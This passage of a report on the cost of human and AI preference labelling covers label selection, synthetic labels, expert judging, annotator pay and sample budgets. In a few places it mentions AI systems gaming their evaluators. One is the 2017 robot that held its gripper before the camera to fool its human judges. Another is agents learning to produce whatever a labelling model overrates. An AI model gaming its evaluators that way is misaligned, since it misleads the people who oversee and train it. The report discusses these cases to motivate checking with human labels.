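| Subspace inference (Zhou and Biyik) | 5 times faster training than an ensemble | Mainly a program |
| Pretraining on related tasks (Hejna and Sadigh) | 20 times fewer labels on the new task | Program; four people in small trials |
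| Best-of-16 choices (Pukdee and colleagues) | 4 times fewer labels | Another reward model |
| Explanations (Karalus) | Clearly faster learning on one task of three | Program |
| Highlighted differences (Lyu and colleagues) | Consistency up from 79% to 89%, time up 39% | 42 people |

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, tested how well programs can replace people as labellers. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run, using either synthetic labels or the majority vote of 50 people on each pair. More than 2,000 people took part. Each agent received 1,000 labels over ten rounds, with pairs chosen by ensemble disagreement. The table gives each agent's score as a share of the score of an agent trained on the true reward.

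| Task | After one round: people | After one round: program | After the last round: people | After the last round: program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

People's labels worked better than the program's at the start, and the two worked about equally well for most of the labelling period. One likely reason for the early advantage is that people could call a tie when two clips were equally bad, while the program always picked a winner. The program's labels did better after labelling ended, by a wide margin on standing. Fifty votes per pair should have removed nearly all the random errors, so a real project with one vote per pair could expect a larger gap.

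Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people struggle to guide an agent whose behaviour is already close to the goal, because the clips look too similar. This is plausible, but agreement among the annotators rose during training, from a kappa of about 0.1 to 0.45, which wouldn't happen if they were increasingly guessing. They may instead have agreed on something the reward formula doesn't measure. If so, the test favours the program, because the same formula supplied the program's answers and scored the agents.

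The experiment also gives a reason not to keep only the pairs on which people agree. After the first round, the researchers trained some agents on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement and others on 100 random pairs. The random pairs gave much better results for standing and walking, and slightly worse ones for running. Labels for pairs with an obvious winner are reliable, but the reward model may not learn much from them.

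### Why the most informative comparison can be the hardest

Reward models in an ensemble agree where labels are plentiful and disagree about differences that no label has covered. Some of those differences are important, such as whether to grip a handle or push the door, but others are too small for a person to see, such as a few degrees in the angle of one joint. Hejna and Sadigh found that the clips their program chose by disagreement often looked identical to people. They added a skip button and chose more of the pairs at random, including the first half of the pairs in the two robot-arm tasks. Skipped comparisons still counted towards the label budget.

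Choosing pairs by information gain avoids those like B in the earlier example, where the models predict a toss-up, but not those where the models make confident, conflicting predictions and a person can hardly see the difference. Suppose pair C is like that, and the annotator gives the wrong answer 40% of the time. The label's expected information then falls from 0.32 bits to 0.01, less than the 0.02 bits from a reliable answer to the easy pair A. The program would have chosen C over A, even though C is less informative and would probably take the annotator longer.

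Harder comparisons can cancel the whole saving from active selection. Suppose a task needs 1,000 random comparisons at 4 seconds each, with an error rate of 10%. That takes 67 minutes. Active selection would need only 500 comparisons at the same error rate, but the pairs it chooses take 7 seconds each and the error rate rises to 20%. Each label then carries (1 − 2 × 0.2)² = 0.36 as much information as a perfect one, instead of (1 − 2 × 0.1)² = 0.64, so the task needs about 890 labels, which take 104 minutes. That is 11% fewer labels but over 50% more annotator time.

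Errors also do more damage when there are few labels. In the SENIOR experiments, making 10% of the program's answers wrong sharply reduced the robot's success. Real annotators often make random errors at a higher rate than that, so a project that plans to rely on a few hundred carefully chosen labels should use some of what it saves to check them.

### When a method repays its engineering cost

Suppose a method takes an engineer a week to build and test, at a cost of $4,000, and halves the number of labels needed. It pays for itself once the original labelling bill exceeds $8,000. That amount covers about a million comparisons of two-second clips at the US minimum wage, but only 80 comparisons that each take a specialist an hour at $100. For most simulated robots and games, spending a week to reduce the number of labels costs more than buying them all.

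Recalculating the rewards of stored steps takes little work when the learning algorithm can already train on old experience, and it doesn't make the annotator's job harder. Ranking is a similarly safe choice for short texts, since it needs only a slightly different screen and training code that keeps the comparisons from each ranking together.

Pretraining on related tasks suits an organisation that plans to teach the same robot many similar skills and has reward formulas for some of them. For a single new task, the earlier labels would cost more than the method saves. Step labels suit work that annotators have to read step by step anyway. Explanations still need a trial that measures people's time before anyone builds a project around them.

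Active selection is harder to recommend in advance, because its benefit depends on whether annotators can answer the comparisons it chooses. A team can test this in a pilot by having the same people label 300 random pairs and 300 selected ones, with some repeats in each group. The team records the time, the skips and the consistency of the answers, then trains a reward model on each group and tests both on a separate set of random pairs. The fair comparison is accuracy per hour of annotators' time, including time spent waiting. If the selected pairs give lower accuracy per hour but higher accuracy per label, they may still be worth using on a physical robot, where producing the clips costs more than judging them.

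## Using AI models to replace or assist annotators

Ranking, selection and reuse get more information from human labels, but people still have to provide every label. A language model can provide them instead, for around a hundredth of the price. This works well for judging ordinary chatbot answers and summaries. On work that takes an expert to judge, models agree with experts less often than experts agree with one another, so a project has to decide which judgements to leave to people.

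### How a model produces a label

A program puts the request, the two answers and some instructions into a prompt, and the model replies with its choice in a fixed form, such as a single letter. Like the instructions for human annotators, these define what "better" means for the task. The model can also reason in writing before it chooses.

Anthropic introduced the approach in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A model compared pairs of answers against a short list of written principles, and its choices replaced human labels for harmlessness, while people still labeled helpfulness. Training on such AI-generated labels became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. In 2023, researchers at Google found that equal numbers of human and AI labels gave similar results.

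Models often favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. For example, a model might choose answer A 55% of the time if order had no effect, but favour whichever answer comes first by 15 percentage points. It would then choose A 70% of the time when A comes first and 40% when A comes second. Asking in both orders and averaging the results brings the figure back to 55%. A project that always put the new system's answer first would overrate the new system.

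Taking the majority of repeated votes reduces the randomness in a model's labels. *Human or Synthetic?*, the 2026 comparison of human and synthetic labels at equal budgets, used the open model Qwen-3-32B to judge every pair 32 times, with the answers in random order, and took the majority vote as the label. On average, 91.9% of votes matched the majority for chatbot answers and 88.1% for summaries. Another 32 votes would therefore usually give the same label, but that label could still be wrong, because any bias the model has, such as a preference for long answers, would affect every vote.

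Thirty-two votes per pair are probably more than most projects need. If a single vote disagrees with the 32-vote majority 8.1% of the time, the majority of three votes disagrees with it 1.9% of the time, at about a tenth of the cost. The 1.9% is a best case, because most disagreements fall on close pairs, where taking three votes helps less, though a wrong label on a near-tie does little harm.

Each vote on chatbot answers cost about $0.0003 at a commercial host's prices. Producing some 105,000 labelled pairs cost $1,068, or $0.0102 per pair. Less than $16 of the total went to generating the conversations and answers, and the rest went to judging. Summaries cost more, at $0.0194 per pair, because judging them involved more text.

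### What the same money buys

*Human or Synthetic?* compares these prices with $1.30 for a human-labelled pair. At these rates, $1,000 buys 769 human-labelled pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones. Earlier comparisons used equal numbers of labels, which ignores the main reason to use a model, its lower cost.

The researchers trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B). They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model from preference labels without a separate reward model. They tested both kinds of data at budgets of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000, and human data also at $13,000, enough for 10,000 pairs. They measured each trained model's win rate on 2,048 new prompts by having a different model, gpt-oss-20b, choose between its answer and a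 reference answer.

Synthetic data matched or beat every human source at every budget where both were tested. Most of its gains came within the first few hundred dollars. At budgets up to $1,000, models trained on HelpSteer3's human labels were hardly more helpful than their untrained versions. At $13,000, they overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo.

On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama reached a win rate of 72% with synthetic data and 59% with $13,000 of human data. Qwen could already summarise fairly well, and its win rate fell from 41% to 20% after training on 230 examples of human data. It took about 6,000 examples to recover and reached only 53% with 12,000, which cost $15,600. In a pilot of a few hundred labels, human data would have looked harmful.

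More synthetic data eventually did harm too. Olmo's win rate on chatbot answers fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 budget, while the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Counting broken-off answers needs no judge and costs almost nothing, so a team can do it throughout training and run a full test when the count jumps, though a steady count doesn't rule out other problems.

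Mixing human and synthetic data didn't help either. The team spent between 95% and 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data. The human share had to be this high because synthetic pairs are so cheap that they slightly outnumber the human ones even at 99%. Almost every mixture did worse than the better of the two pure sources, and Llama's summaries won only 52 to 56% of the time, less than with either source alone. However, the team mixed the data by budget share and did not choose which examples most needed a human annotator.

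Human data also varied widely in quality. Training on SHP, which infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, made all three models worse. Cleaning the data and restricting its topics didn't fix this. Reddit scores reflect humor and early visibility as well as helpfulness, and the comments don't read like an assistant's answers.

### How far the result carries

The $1.30 figure is an estimate, calculated by dividing the crowdworker costs of a 2022 Anthropic project (at least $60,000) by the number of examples collected. That project paid people to try to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot, which is different work from comparing two finished answers. The conclusions were the same at prices between $1.00 and $1.60.

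A much lower price for human labels wouldn't have changed the results either. A $1,000 budget covers 10,000 human labels only if each costs 10 cents, but 75 seconds of reading costs 15 cents even at the US minimum wage. For summaries, the price hardly matters, because human data performed worse even with thirteen times as much money.

The choice of judge is a more serious concern. One model labelled the synthetic data and another scored the results, so any bias the two share, such as towards a certain style, would favour the synthetic data. The researchers compared the scoring model with two people from their own team, on 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, the two people agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the model 72% and 76%. On summaries, they agreed with each other 60% of the time and with the model 78% and 66%. With 50 comparisons, each figure has a standard error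 of 6 or 7 percentage points, so the model could be noticeably worse than a person without the check revealing it.

The two datasets in the experiment also differed in their summaries, not only their labels. The human-labelled summaries date from 2020, while a much newer model wrote the synthetic ones. Each trained model began by imitating the preferred summaries, so some of the synthetic data's advantage probably comes from better summaries. To compare the labels alone, a project that already has its answers should give the same few hundred pairs to annotators and to a model, train on each set of labels, and have people judge the results.

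Finally, the tasks needed no specialist. Any careful reader can compare two summaries of a Reddit post, and evidently so can a model with 32 billion parameters, but the most expensive labels are for work that few people can judge.

### Judging robots from pictures

A model that accepts images can label robot behaviour. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna ranked three to five still frames from a simulated robot arm's attempts by how close each was to completing the task. People find such rankings hard when the frames look alike, which is one reason robotics projects usually ask them to compare only two at a time. A model doesn't tire and can rank the whole group in one request.

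The reward model learned from these rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the options, then the best of those that remain. For three frames with predicted rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is

e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) × e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.665 × 0.731 ≈ 0.49

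Training raises this probability for the rankings the model gave. With two options, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

The best configuration reached a mean success rate of 86% and did as well at opening a drawer as a robot trained with access to the true reward. Rankings didn't clearly beat pairs. At least one ranking size was competitive with the other methods in each of the three tasks, but the best size varied, so a project would have to try several.

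Having a model judge still images can remove the annotator from the training loop altogether for a task like opening a drawer, provided that progress is visible in a single frame. A frame doesn't show speed or force, and the robot in OpenAI's 2017 work that held its gripper in front of the camera would probably fool a model as easily as it fooled people.

### Work that takes an expert to judge

AI models are also much cheaper than human annotators on long and difficult material. Reading two search-agent trajectories of 65,100 tokens each takes a person nearly seven hours, which costs about $135 at $20 an hour. At the rates in *Human or Synthetic?*, processing both with Qwen-3-32B costs about 4 cents, and 32 votes cost about $1.20. Stronger models cost more per token, but the price would have to rise about a hundredfold before 32 votes cost as much as one person's reading. The value of the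 labels still depends on their accuracy.

OpenAI trained a model to compare professional work as GDPval's experts do. Patwardhan and colleagues report that it agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If everyone's errors are independent, these rates imply that the experts were wrong about 18% of the time and the model about 25%. A label from the model then carries a little under 60% as much information as an expert's. Since an expert comparison takes over an hour, the time saved would easily justify the lost information if the model's errors were random.

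Nobody has shown that AI models are adequate substitutes for expert annotators. A model that misses a wrong formula in a well-formatted spreadsheet will miss many such errors, and training on its labels would reward good formatting over correct sums. OpenAI doesn't regard its 2025 grader as a full substitute for experts and doesn't provide the grader's results for every task, though a current model might do better.

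The evidence on research proposals is less encouraging. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and ten researchers scored them on a five-point scale. Four people read each group of three proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs on which a researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other.

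Other researchers matched these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and almost all the others scored within the range that guessing could produce. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 percentage points. Newer models didn't necessarily do better. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released after Fable 5, scored near chance.

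| What is being compared | People with each other | Model with people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 80% | 72% and 76% | *Human or Synthetic?* |
| Summaries | 60% | 78% and 66% | *Human or Synthetic?* |
| Professional work | 71% | 66% | Patwardhan and colleagues |
| Safety research proposals | 77% | 60% | Baig and colleagues |

Some of the models' failures on proposals have simple causes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The researchers averaged both orders, which cancels this bias but doesn't improve a model's judgement, and the models with the largest changes still tended to do worst. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. For the other 18 pairs,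 Baig and colleagues found that hiding the question raised models' accuracy by 17 points.

Showing models examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' written justifications show that they often learned shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A team that hopes to turn a general model into an expert judge with a few dozen labeled examples should test it on proposals and researchers that aren't in those examples.

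The human labels were also hard to get. For every five questions, each researcher spent 90 minutes reading and another 60 in discussion. This took 90 hours in all, or almost an hour for each pair in the test. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, they agreed on 49% of all 353 comparisons. Agreement was 68% for revised preferences that a researcher felt strongly confident about, but these were only 65 of the comparisons. For most pairs, then, neither a model nor another researcher could have supplied a reliable label.

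A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* allowed only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, which is too little for a considered opinion, and that the models used few tokens and couldn't search the web. Fable 5 did score higher with more effort, rising from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest. A larger objection is that the test measures agreement with researchers, not whether a proposal would have worked. A project that can measure results should prefer them to anyone's opinion, but such a project hardly needs preference labels.

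Agent trajectories are also expensive to annotate. Liang and colleagues built a system in which the same model examines a failed search three times: once freely, once backwards from each requirement that the answer didn't meet, and once forwards against a plan of what the search should have covered. A final pass rereads the messages around the suspected errors and picks one. It can accept one report's conclusion over those of the other two if the evidence supports it.

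With GPT-5.5, this system chose the exact step marked by the human annotators in 44.9% of cases, and a step within the range they considered acceptable in 58.7%. The best simpler method reached 39.0% and 51.9%. The system identified the right place and the right cause and proposed an adequate repair in only 32.3% of cases. Students in LongRCA Bench agreed with each other on the step only 40.3% of the time, so 44.9% may be closer to human performance than it looks. But the annotators here saw an AI model's suggestions as they worked, which could have moved their answers towards those of other models.

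### Sending only some items to people

A project can divide its comparisons between human annotators and a model. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a program from the research institute Ai2 that assigns each comparison to people or to a model. The team first built MultiPref, a dataset of more than 10,000 comparisons labelled by both people and GPT-4. It then trained reward models on different mixtures of the human and GPT-4 labels, and fitted a formula that predicts a reward model's score from the kinds of items that people labelled, such as those with long prompts or very similar answers. The program uses the formula to predict scores for many possible mixtures without training on them, and picks the mixture with the highest.

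The best mixture of human and synthetic labels for MultiPref used human labels for about 37% of the comparisons and scored higher on RewardBench than human labels alone. At $1.30 per human label and $0.01 per synthetic label, this mixture costs about $0.49 per comparison, over 60% less than using only human labels. The pattern was similar on other datasets.

Human labels helped most on requests of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern. Miranda suggests that a model can handle the simple requests, while the most complex are at least as hard for people as for the model. *Human or Synthetic?* combined separate datasets in fixed proportions, whereas here both sources could label the same pair, and the program chose the label that would help more.

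A new project can't get this saving straight away, because the formula needs a collection that both people and a model have labelled in full. A team can use the general rule or fit its own on a pilot. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the right share of human labels today is probably lower for everyday requests. No similar measurement exists for specialist work.

A cheaper rule is to send human annotators the pairs on which the model's repeated votes are split. If 20 of 32 votes favour one answer, the model's preference is weak, and a human label may settle which answer is better. This rule misses pairs on which the model is confidently wrong, so people should also label a random sample of the unanimous pairs.

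### Drafts and critiques for people to check

A model can also do part of the annotator's work and leave the decision to a person. In *Failure as a Process*, the study of coding agents with 63,000 steps to label, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted a structured annotation of each trajectory with supporting evidence. Two people then separately reviewed the complete trajectory, checked the evidence and decided every label. On the failed trajectories, their agreement (kappa) was between 0.78 and 0.94 for the main labels, compared with 0.40 for the unaided students in LongRCA Bench.

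Part of that difference may be a real improvement, since a draft can point annotators to evidence they could have missed. But two annotators who start from the same draft will also agree whenever both accept its mistakes. High agreement between aided annotators is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, because kappa would also be high if they accepted every draft without checking it.

The time saved depends on how much annotators still have to read. If they review the whole trajectory, as these annotators did, the draft saves them searching and writing but not reading. The *Counsel* annotators, who only checked flagged errors, took a quarter to a third less time per trajectory than the unaided *TRAIL* annotators, but the two groups read different trajectories. Liang and colleagues had a model propose regions that might contain an error, which annotators then verified, corrected or discarded.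 Annotators who read only those regions would save far more time but could miss errors elsewhere.

The harm from a poor draft depends on how often annotators catch its mistakes. If the draft gives an acceptable step 59% of the time, like the best system above, 41% of drafts are wrong. Annotators who correct 70% of those still have errors in 12% of their labels. Annotators who correct only 40% have errors in 25%, even though they may work faster and agree with each other more. Drafts help non-specialists most but also mislead them most easily. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, researchers with less detailed knowledge were more likely to switch to an AI judge's answer.

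A model can write critiques that list possible faults in an answer, and the annotator checks each one. This leaves more of the judgement to the annotator than having the model propose a label. Checking is often quick because a critique can identify the location of a possible fault, such as a specific line of a program. OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reports that critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead them.

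In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI used a model to help annotators by critiquing code. Annotators preferred the model's critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time on naturally occurring errors. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it found about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones, so the combination is more accurate than the model alone but not cheaper. A critique also covers only the faults the model can detect, and annotators may stop looking for others once they have dealt with those.

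To measure over-acceptance, a team can hide the draft for a random tenth of the items and compare those labels with the aided ones. This shows both the time saved and any shift in the answers. The team can also replace some drafts with deliberately wrong ones. If annotators accept 30 of 100 wrong drafts, the true rate is probably between 21 and 39%, and the instructions or the interface need to change. Asking annotators for a provisional answer before showing the draft also guards against over-acceptance, but it loses most of the time saved.

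### Human labels to check the model

Even a project that trains only on synthetic labels needs some human ones, because adding more model votes cannot reveal a bias that they all share. The simplest check is to have two people and the model label the same random sample of comparisons. If the model agrees with each person about as often as they agree with each other, it can probably replace human annotators for that kind of item. The sample needs several hundred comparisons, since a measured agreement of 70% has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points with 400 comparisons and 6.5 points with 50 comparisons.

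The same sample can correct the model's results. Suppose a model judges 10,000 comparisons between an old chatbot and a new one, and the new one wins 62%. People then label a random sample of 400 of them. In that sample, the new chatbot wins 61% according to the model and 55% according to the people, so the model overrates it by about 6 points. Subtracting those 6 points from 62% gives a corrected figure of 56%.

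If the model and the annotators disagree on 10% of the sample, the corrected figure has a standard error of 1.6 points. The 400 human labels alone would give 2.5 points, and the team would need over 900 to reach 1.6 without the model. The benefit disappears once disagreement reaches about 25%. At 34%, the rate for GDPval's automated grader, the standard error is 2.9 points, and the team would do better to ignore the model's labels. Giving those labels less weight in the correction would still help, but would save only about a tenth of the human labels. Models therefore save fewer human labels on tasks where labels are more expensive.

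The labelling model also has to be checked against human labels throughout training, because the agent will learn to produce whatever the labelling model overrates, as it would with a reward model. Each round needs a few hundred fresh human labels. Annotators should give these labels before seeing the model's choice, and specialist work needs specialist annotators.

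## Drawing up a budget

A budget needs an estimate for every term of the cost identity: number of comparisons, judgements per comparison, hours per judgement, hourly price and overhead. The first three depend on the task, and a team can measure them in a pilot. The hourly price depends on who else is hiring, and AI companies now hire annotators on a very large scale.

### What an hour of judgement costs

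In late 2026, advertised pay ranges from $6 to $400 an hour. The lowest rate is for a general labelling job open to applicants in most countries, listed in AITraining.jobs' *Data Annotator at micro1, $6–$10/hr*. Recruiters offer attorneys $400, specialists in condensed matter physics $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The median of 3,262 advertised rates in early December was $50, and AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* gives $35 to $150 as the typical range.

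Rates for the same skill can vary widely between companies. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median rates of companies that recruit annotators. These medians range from $20 to $141 an hour for law and from $37 to $180 for medicine and nursing. Some of the gap arises because the companies hire in different countries. But even among jobs open to US residents, the best-paying company typically advertises more than four times the rate of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. A team should therefore get several quotes before settling on a price.

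Advertised rates aren't average earnings. The $400 rate applies to particular openings for civil rights attorneys, while the reported average at Mercor, a San Francisco company that supplies annotators to OpenAI, Anthropic and others, was $110 in October. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026), which gives that average, adds that listings don't show how common specialist work is or how steady the paid hours are.

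Mercor's payroll suggests that its contractors work few hours. The company pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to a New York Times article republished in The Star as *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). If those are the people active in a given week, each receives about $930 a week on average, or eight and a half hours' pay at $110 an hour. A project also can't hurry an expert who works one day a week.

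Ordinary annotators earn much less. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 US data workers in 2025 and found a median wage of $15 an hour. It recruited them through social media and worker networks, so dissatisfied workers may be overrepresented, but it records actual earnings rather than advertised pay. The budgets below use $15 an hour for general work and $100 for professional work.

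### Overheads

A client who hires through a supplier pays more than the annotator receives. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that contractors get 60 to 70% of Mercor's gross revenue. By that estimate, clients pay $1.43 to $1.67 for each dollar an expert receives, so an expert who earns $100 an hour costs them about $150 an hour.

The supplier's share pays for software, recruitment and screening. Mercor partly automates recruitment and screening by having an AI system interview applicants on video, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries. Foody gives no dollar amounts, so the ratio can't be turned into a cost per label.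 A team that recruits its own annotators keeps the supplier's share but has to do this work itself.

Somebody on the client's side still has to write the guidelines, answer annotators' questions and review their work. Writing guidelines costs about the same for 1,000 labels as for 100,000, while the cost of review grows with the number of labels. Training costs grow with the number of annotators, so training a few people who stay is cheaper than training many who leave. Training is also easy to cut from a budget. In the union survey, 87% of respondents said they were regularly given tasks without adequate training.

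Annotators also wait for work. About two-thirds of those surveyed spent at least three hours a week at their computers with no tasks available, and a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for that time. The median working week was 29 paid hours, so paying for three idle hours would add about 10% to the wage bill, and paying for eight would add 28%. A project that doesn't pay for waiting time saves this money but is likely to lose annotators to other projects and have to train replacements.

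### Budget 1: a simulated robot

The first budget repeats one of the 2017 robot tasks at current wages. It assumes 700 comparisons, one judgement each, 4 seconds per judgement and $15 an hour:

700 × 1 × (4 ÷ 3,600) × $15 = $11.67

The overheads cost far more than the judging. Suppose an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends a day on the instructions and the labelling screen, which comes to $800. The annotator needs half an hour of training and then has to be available for three hours while the agent trains, although the judging takes only 47 minutes. Those three and a half hours add $52.50 in wages, of which $11.67 is for judging. The total is about $850, and judging accounts for little more than 1% of it.

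Collecting fewer labels would save almost nothing here. The annotator could give 1,400 answers in the same three hours at no extra cost, so the team should collect more labels than it expects to need. The budget leaves out computing and assumes a simulator that already works.

### Budget 2: general chat answers

The second budget covers 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers at $1.30 each, the estimate that *Human or Synthetic?* derived from a 2022 crowdwork project:

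10,000 × $1.30 = $13,000

A price per label combines time and hourly pay, so it helps to consider them separately. At $15 an hour, $1.30 pays for 5.2 minutes, which is plenty for two short answers. At the median advertised rate of $50 an hour, it pays for 94 seconds. Reading two 150-word answers takes 75 seconds, which leaves 19 to decide. Longer answers, or annotators at $50 an hour, would need a higher price per label.

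Suppose the team hires annotators directly through a crowdsourcing site. It screens 100 candidates with ten pairs each ($1,300), adds 13% for gold items, repeats and audits ($1,690), and replaces discarded labels, assuming it loses about 15%, as in one of the studies above ($2,340). It also buys two extra votes on each of the 1,000 pairs it keeps for testing ($2,600). A researcher at $100 an hour spends 60 hours on guidelines and review ($6,000). The total is about $27,000, or $2.70 per pair.

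A managed supplier may not want a job this small, since the $500,000 contract that Lambert called one of the smaller ones is nearly forty times as large.

The team should also price the alternative of having a model label the same 10,000 pairs, which would cost about $100. Three human votes on each of 1,000 test pairs ($3,900) and the same 60 hours of the researcher's time would bring the total to about $10,000 before screening. This version is the better starting point for everyday chat, as most of the experiments in *Human or Synthetic?* suggest.

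### Budget 3: professional work

The third budget is for work such as contracts or financial models. It assumes 2,000 comparisons, two experts on each, one hour per judgement and $100 an hour:

2,000 × 2 × 1 × $100 = $400,000

One hour is slightly less than the GDPval experts needed. The judging comes to 4,000 hours, which would take 24 experts about 20 weeks if each worked eight and a half hours a week. The table adds overheads and is based on hiring everyone through a supplier that charges $150 for each $100 of pay.

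| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' pay for judging | 4,000 hours at $100 | $400,000 |
| Supplier's share | Half as much again | $200,000 |
| Guidelines and management | One person for 20 weeks at $100 an hour | $80,000 |
| Paid waiting | Half an hour a week for each expert | $36,000 |
| Repeating bad judgements | 5% of the total | $30,000 |
| Training | 8 hours for each expert | $28,800 |
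| Audits | 100 judgements | $15,000 |
| Software | Labelling tool and automatic checks | $10,000 |
| Total | | $799,800 |

The full cost is twice the labelling bill. It excludes the computing needed to produce the work and train the models.

The budget also assumes that the reward model has already learned from general or synthetic labels. Judging by Gao and colleagues' results, 2,000 comparisons would be too few to train one well from scratch.

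### Which factor matters most

The identity multiplies its factors, so doubling any one of them doubles the labelling cost. Some factors are likely to be further from the first guess than others. The next table changes one factor at a time and leaves out overheads.

| Factor | Low | Planned | High | Cost at low | Cost at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
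| Judgements per comparison | 1 | 2 | 3 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Hours per judgement | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Hourly price | $50 | $100 | $400 | $200,000 | $1,600,000 |

If every factor came out low, the bill would be $25,000, and if every factor came out high, it would be $12 million.

Price has the widest range in the table, but the team can settle it first by getting a quote from a supplier. Timing fifty judgements gives a fair estimate of the hours. The number of comparisons is the most dangerous factor to guess. It depends on how fast the reward model improves, so it becomes clear last, after the team has spent much of the money.

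Time is the factor a designer can change most. Lawyers compared documents in a median of 1.92 minutes, while reading two long search-agent trajectories takes nearly seven hours. With the rest of the plan unchanged, the lawyers' time would reduce the bill to $12,800, and the trajectory reading time would raise it to $2.8 million. These are different tasks, but a designer often has some choice about how much material each question covers. Judging whether a contract's liability clause protects the client takes much less time than judging which of two contracts is better.

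The factors also affect one another. Suppose annotators paid $50 an hour have an error rate of 30%, compared with 18% for those paid $100. By the formula for repeated labels, the project would need about 2.6 times as many labels from the cheaper group, so using that group would raise the bill by 28%.

The easiest way to save money is to have only one expert label most comparisons. With an 18% error rate, two labels on separate comparisons carry about 40% more information than two labels on the same one. The team needs second labels to measure agreement and to make a reliable test set, but 400 comparisons with two labels are enough for both. Labelling the other 1,600 once reduces the bill from $400,000 to $240,000. This assumes that extra comparisons cost little to produce, as they usually do with a language model.

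### The order of work

The team should start with a pilot and commit the rest of the money in stages. A reasonable pilot for the professional project is 200 comparisons, each judged by two experts, which costs $40,000 before overhead. The guidelines have to be ready before the pilot starts, because the pilot tests them too.

The pilot's 400 judgements are used to estimate the average time, which should be accurate to within about 5%, and the error rate. If the experts agree on 71% of the comparisons, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, and the implied error rate is probably between 15 and 20%. If they agree on only 55%, the team should stop and read the disagreements, because either the guidelines are unclear or the question has no settled answer. In both cases, the remaining $360,000 would buy very little.

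Two hundred comparisons are too few to plot a learning curve. To plot one, the team buys labels in batches, retrains the reward model after each batch, and tests it on the same 400 reserved comparisons. Each batch should double the total number of labels, because the effect of a smaller batch would be hard to distinguish from chance on a test set of that size.

The team can then write a stopping rule, ideally before the first large batch, when nobody is attached to the project yet. The simplest rule is a maximum price for each further point of accuracy. Under the formula by Aouad and colleagues, each doubling of the number of comparisons adds almost as much accuracy as the last but costs twice as much. If going from 1,000 to 2,000 comparisons adds 3 points for $200,000, each point costs about $67,000. Going from 2,000 to 4,000 would add about 2.9 points for $400,000, or about $140,000 each.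 A team that values a point at $100,000 should stop at 2,000.

The experts' own errors also limit the target accuracy. If their error rate is 18%, the target has to be below 82%.

The team reserves expert labels for testing before any training begins. It picks the 400 test comparisons at random and keeps them out of every training set. It also sets aside money for new test comparisons. After each round of training, experts can compare 100 pieces of work from the new agent with 100 from the old one, without knowing which is which. With one expert on each pair, each round of comparisons costs $10,000. If money runs short, the team cuts expert labels for training rather than testing, since a model can supply many of the training labels.

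### Signs of a bad budget

Some faults are visible in the budget itself, such as a quote that is lower than the cost of reading the material. Reading two 150-word answers costs 31 cents at $15 an hour, so if a pair is quoted at 20 cents, either the annotators earn less than that or they aren't reading both answers in full. A plan that buys every label before the first training run leaves no money to label behaviour that appears later. If the plan doesn't include money for testing, nobody will know whether the labels worked.

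Other faults appear during collection, and falling response times are often the first. Annotators get faster with practice, but their accuracy on gold items should then hold steady. If accuracy falls too, the project is probably paying for too little time. In the union survey, more than half of the workers with a target time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

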